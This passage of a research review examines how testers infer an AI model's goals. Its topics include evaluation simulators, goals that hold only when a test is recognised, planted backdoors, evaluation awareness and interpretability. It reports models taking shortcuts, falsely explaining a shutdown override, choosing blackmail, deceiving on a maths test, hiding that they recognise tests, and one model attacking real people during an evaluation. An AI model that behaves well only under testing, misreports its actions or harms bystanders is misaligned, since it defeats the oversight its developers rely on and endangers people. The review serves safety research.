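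*Model Incrimination* concludes from such experiments that the model has a real disposition to choose options that take less effort. The paper could not establish whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers let the model choose how much of its work a review would cover. A narrow review would have missed a shortcut, but the model chose it no more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors. This is some evidence against deliberate concealment, but the model might have misunderstood the choice or had some other reason not to hide the shortcut.

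### The model's own account

Asking a model why it acted is easier than running experiments, but its answer depends on how the question is asked. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investors' email, it cited investor protection in every case, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, but removing the ethical problem had by far the largest effect on its behaviour. When Aditya and Gerson asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which fits the experimental results better.

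Other accounts that models give of their behavior are false. When Schlatter and colleagues asked models to explain what they had done about the shutdown, one replied that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, although it had been instructed not to.

The reasoning a model writes before acting is a better source of hypotheses, but it also needs testing. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied four reasoning models in a blackmail scenario by replacing sentences in their reasoning and letting them continue. Replacing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while replacing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. In the maths-test experiment, by contrast, Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced R1's sentences about being the same model as the previous instance. Its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences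 contributed to the decision but didn't fully explain it.

A model can also learn to give a reason that makes little difference to what it does. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of a model on the same five rules. The first learned the rules without a reason, the second learned that they were binding because its constitution assigned them, and the third learned that most of them served American interests. When asked about their choices, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But all three behaved similarly on tests of honesty and misalignment, even after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

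The reasons might still matter in situations these tests didn't include. For example, if honesty would clearly damage American interests, the third version would have a reason to lie that the other two lacked. If it stayed honest anyway, its stated reason would look more like a phrase it had learned to repeat.

### Different prompts, different goals

All these methods are meant to find a goal that the model has in more than one prompt, but the model may not have one. Elstner summarises experiments in which language-model agents could pursue aims such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or protecting their goals. The agents almost never schemed by default, and the highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompt passages designed to encourage independent, goal-directed action could make scheming common, while passages from real products rarely did. Such a passage might reveal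 an existing goal or supply a new one.

Adding a human opponent can make a similar difference. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it, but it stopped most of the cheating when it played against a human. The model might care about treating people fairly, or it might see a puzzle without an opponent as a challenge to beat by any means.

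Højmark and colleagues therefore describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. A model might reason about graders when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats. According to the essay, a model may not even have coherent motives, since one part of the network could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The essay defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts. The factor must be simple because a reward function that can change with every prompt would fit anything a model did and could not predict its behaviour on the next prompt.

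## Ambiguity that no environment test removes

After running every environment they can build, a tester will usually have several candidate goals left. Some of these differ in ways that never affect behaviour. Others would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the tester can't build that environment, never thought of the goal, or is studying a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

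### Differences that never affect behaviour

No test can reveal the units of a greedy agent's reward or rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which the agent has the opposite goal and chooses the actions that serve it worst. The choice of units is harmless. The mirror image matters only if someone gives the inferred reward to another system, and developers who know what training rewarded have good reason to reject that interpretation.

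### Environments out of reach

A tester can give the delivery robot a rain switch in a simulator and see how the robot uses it, but some situations are harder to reproduce. No laboratory can put a model in sole charge of a country's power grid for a year, and a simulated grid is a good substitute only if the model acts there as it would on the real one.

This ambiguity matters only if the model may end up in such an environment. Its owners can decide to keep it out, but they then give up whatever it could have done there.

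### Goals nobody listed

Suppose a network goes left or right depending on three yes-or-no features of a level. The features make eight situations, so there are 256 possible rules for choosing a direction. After a tester has tried seven situations, two rules still fit the results, and they disagree about the eighth. With 20 features there are more than a million situations, so even 10,000 tests leave about 99% of them untried. A tester who draws conclusions about the rest is assuming that the network's rule is simple, for example that it depends on only one or two features.

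A goal missing from the list can call for any behaviour in the untried situations. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by randomising features that seem irrelevant. If the network follows one of them, it will make choices that no listed goal predicts, which at least shows that the list is incomplete.

### What training can leave open

Success in training doesn't rule out these goals either. Friedl and colleagues construct an agent to prove that ambiguous training can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Let U be the intended objective and V be another objective with the same best policies in training but widely different ones elsewhere. An agent that acts optimally for V everywhere does as well at U in training as any agent could, but fails badly at U in some other environment. If training can produce every agent that is optimal in the training environments, it can produce this one.

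The same construction applies to tests. If U and V have the same best policies in all the training and test environments, the agent passes every test too.

Friedl and colleagues apply this result to models that answer questions. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the weather but have no measurements of sunshine, so they can grade its answers about sunshine only against their own best guess. The model might learn to report what it believes, or to report what its evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call a model that does the latter an evaluation simulator. They count an answer as honest if the model considers it the most probable one, even if it is false.

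If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every optimal model is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer who grades code misses 70% of one kind of bug. A model that can see the bug will get more reward by calling the code correct, because that is the engineer's most likely verdict. If the engineer misses only 30% of these bugs, the most likely verdict is also the true one, so the model gets more reward by answering honestly.

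Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the model may become an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes on some other questions. Training is ambiguous in this case because honesty and copying the evaluator lead to the same answers on the training questions.

"May" here means that training is indifferent between two agents, in the sense that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore describes an outcome developers can't rule out, without giving its probability. A training method might strongly tend to produce honest models, and the theorem would no longer apply to developers who knew this. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agents act optimally under every change of environment, and that developers and model share the same variables, so that each question has one clear meaning. The theorem about predictable mistakes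 is narrower, because it covers only agents whose answers don't affect the rest of the environment.

A tester can sometimes separate honest models from evaluation simulators, for example by planting a bug that the evaluator would miss and making sure the model doesn't think the evaluator knows about it. An honest model will report the bug and an evaluation simulator won't. When nobody knows the answer to a question, the tester can still learn something if the model contradicts what its evaluators firmly believe. If the model agrees with them, it may be honest or just copying them.

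### Goals that depend on whether it is a test

A goal can be conditional. The goals "follow the user's instructions" and "follow the user's instructions if this might be a test, and otherwise finish the task by any means" lead to the same behaviour in every test the model recognises.

Suppose a model with the conditional goal breaks the rules half the time when it suspects nothing, and recognises 98% of tests. It breaks the rules in only 1% of tests. Each clean test multiplies the odds for the intended goal by 1/0.99, so 100 independent clean tests multiply them by only about 2.7. Ten clean tests that the model didn't recognise would multiply them by 1,024. If it recognised every test, no number of clean tests would change the odds.

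Someone who controls training can also deliberately plant a behaviour that appears only under a hidden condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that testing can't detect some planted behaviours, and that for certain learning algorithms even full access to the weights doesn't reveal them.

This kind of secrecy has limits when an attacker can plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples, the case Kaneko (2026) considers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If a network can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

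A condition that a model picked up by accident does not depend on a secret key, so it is presumably learnable as well. But a tester who has seen only good behaviour does not have the examples of triggering inputs that Kaneko's defender starts with.

### How often models suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean the model believed it was. If it considered the possibility just as often in ordinary use, doing so wouldn't help it distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

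Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, gives a lower figure for a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

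Models can recognise tests far more often than they say so in writing. In AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

The ability to recognise tests has also spread quickly between developers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

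### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests is not a problem for testers if it acts the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how far Mythos 5.2 has this property, called evaluation invariance. The system card shows that the model's suspicion of being tested shaped some of its choices, but not whether the suspicion made it behave better or worse, or by how much.

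A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

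Fable 5.2 might have been hiding its willingness to take shortcuts. Or it might have taken the line to mean that shortcuts weren't wanted, in which case a model trying to do as asked would also have stopped. A tester could distinguish these explanations with a line that discourages shortcuts without mentioning a test. peralice, who calls the results very tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of such traps. Yet it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, which suggests that the traps made it look more honest than it was.

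Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports a similar effect. According to a summary of the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

But tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and ordinary use was largest for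 the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

So these models' beliefs about what a test measured mattered more than whether they knew it was a test. This is evidence against a general rule that models behave better when they suspect a test, but weaker evidence against a conditional goal that applies only in rare, high-stakes situations, because such situations would hardly affect an average.

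### Realistic tests and ordinary use

One remedy is to make tests harder for the model to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work. A few unrecognised tests can be more informative than hundreds of recognised ones. But the most informative tests offer the model a chance to do serious harm, and the surest way to make that chance convincing is to use a setting where the model could actually cause the harm.

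In a July 2026 accident during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

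Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only in tests would act the same way there as a model with the intended goal.

Another remedy is to watch models in ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A model that took such a situation for a test would be mistaken. But ordinary use seldom contains the choices that matter most, and any harm is real. Even 10,000 uses without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 violations a day in a system with a million daily uses.

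Developers often have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model may appear harmless when it recognises a test and behave differently once deployed, and expects more capable models to hide this better.

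### Looking inside the network

The strongest argument for studying a network's internals is that a conditional goal must have some basis in the weights, even if it never shows in tests. An investigator who found the internal signal for "this is a test" could suppress it and see whether the model behaved differently. The test would not have to look real, because the model would act as if it were not being tested.

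The main objection is that a model's internals may support many explanations. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that there are other kinds of explanation. For example, some early researchers described a network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states.

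Even circuits alone can give thousands of explanations of how a network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A".

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had about 536 valid interpretations each on average as a set of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network.

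The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, much as watching an agent in several environments reduces the number of rewards that fit its behavior. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one interpretation.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem might be smaller in models trained on far more varied tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects this should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

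However, testers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. If suppressing a signal makes a model start breaking rules, that is a warning regardless of which circuit carries the signal. The tester still has to know what the signal represents, because suppressing a signal that also supports the model's general caution could cause violations even in a model that never treated tests differently.

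### Using what training tends to produce

Where two goals predict the same test results, the tester's conclusion depends entirely on how likely each goal was beforehand.

The best argument for relying on such prior odds is that real training makes some goals more likely than others. Brown and Young, for instance, could predict most of their maze networks' preferences from training history alone. If developers knew that a training method almost never produced conditional goals, they could reasonably trust a model that passed its tests.

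Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of argument for large models. It concludes that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. This conclusion rests partly on tests of the models themselves, and partly on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, and an assessment of the actual training. A goal that changes when the model recognises a test is closer to what the report calls context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues only that the expected harm from severe, unknown cases of this kind is low.

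The main objection is that knowledge of what training produces comes largely from testing earlier models. If those models couldn't recognise tests, the evidence about them is sound, but newer models differ from them in that ability. If they could, their good results are as ambiguous as those of newer models. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

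In one such case, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested after the July incident. But they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Someone who already had strong confidence in the training would favour the first explanation, but the good behaviour alone can't justify that confidence.

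Experiments on networks with known training histories are a better source of prior odds, because researchers can train many networks and count the results. But those odds describe a typical network, and a developer might still deploy a rare exception like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

### Is there a fact about the goal?

If two descriptions of a model's goal make the same predictions in every possible environment, then on a strong version of Dennett's view, no further fact could make one true and the other false. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the view with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict how bears will respond to a changing climate, whatever is going on in the bear's head.

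Dennett's view removes the puzzle only for differences that never affect behaviour. A model that always follows instructions and one that follows them only in tests would act differently in ordinary use, so the best predictive description of each is different, even if no tester has yet seen the difference. Someone who accepts the view still has to find out which of the two models they have.

Opponents answer that internal structure can show which description is correct when several fit the behaviour equally well. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about belief. Some define it by internal representations and others by its connection to behaviour, as Friedl and colleagues explain.

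Suppose two networks make identical moves in every level. One works out where the coin is and plans a route to it, while the other has stored a separate move for every possible screen. An opponent of Dennett's view would argue that only the first has the goal of reaching coins. The difference could matter in practice, because changing how the first network represents coins might redirect it in every level, while the second would need a separate change for each screen.

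A defender of Dennett's view can accept all this by requiring a good description to also predict the effects of changes to the weights. The two sides then disagree only about descriptions that no intervention, inside or outside the network, could tell apart.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour alone doesn't reveal how harmful it believes its decisions to be. Suppose each of two treatments cures half of all patients. An AI might believe that both cure the same half, or that each cures the half that the other doesn't. Under the second belief, choosing treatment 1 harms every patient it fails to cure, because treatment 2 would have cured them. An AI that cares only about the number of cures will act the same way under either belief.

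On Dennett's view, there is a fact about which belief the AI has only if the belief would affect something else it might do. On the opposing view, the network's structure could determine which belief the AI has, but an investigator would need a way to choose between rival accounts of that structure. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. They doubt that even these standards would always leave a single explanation.
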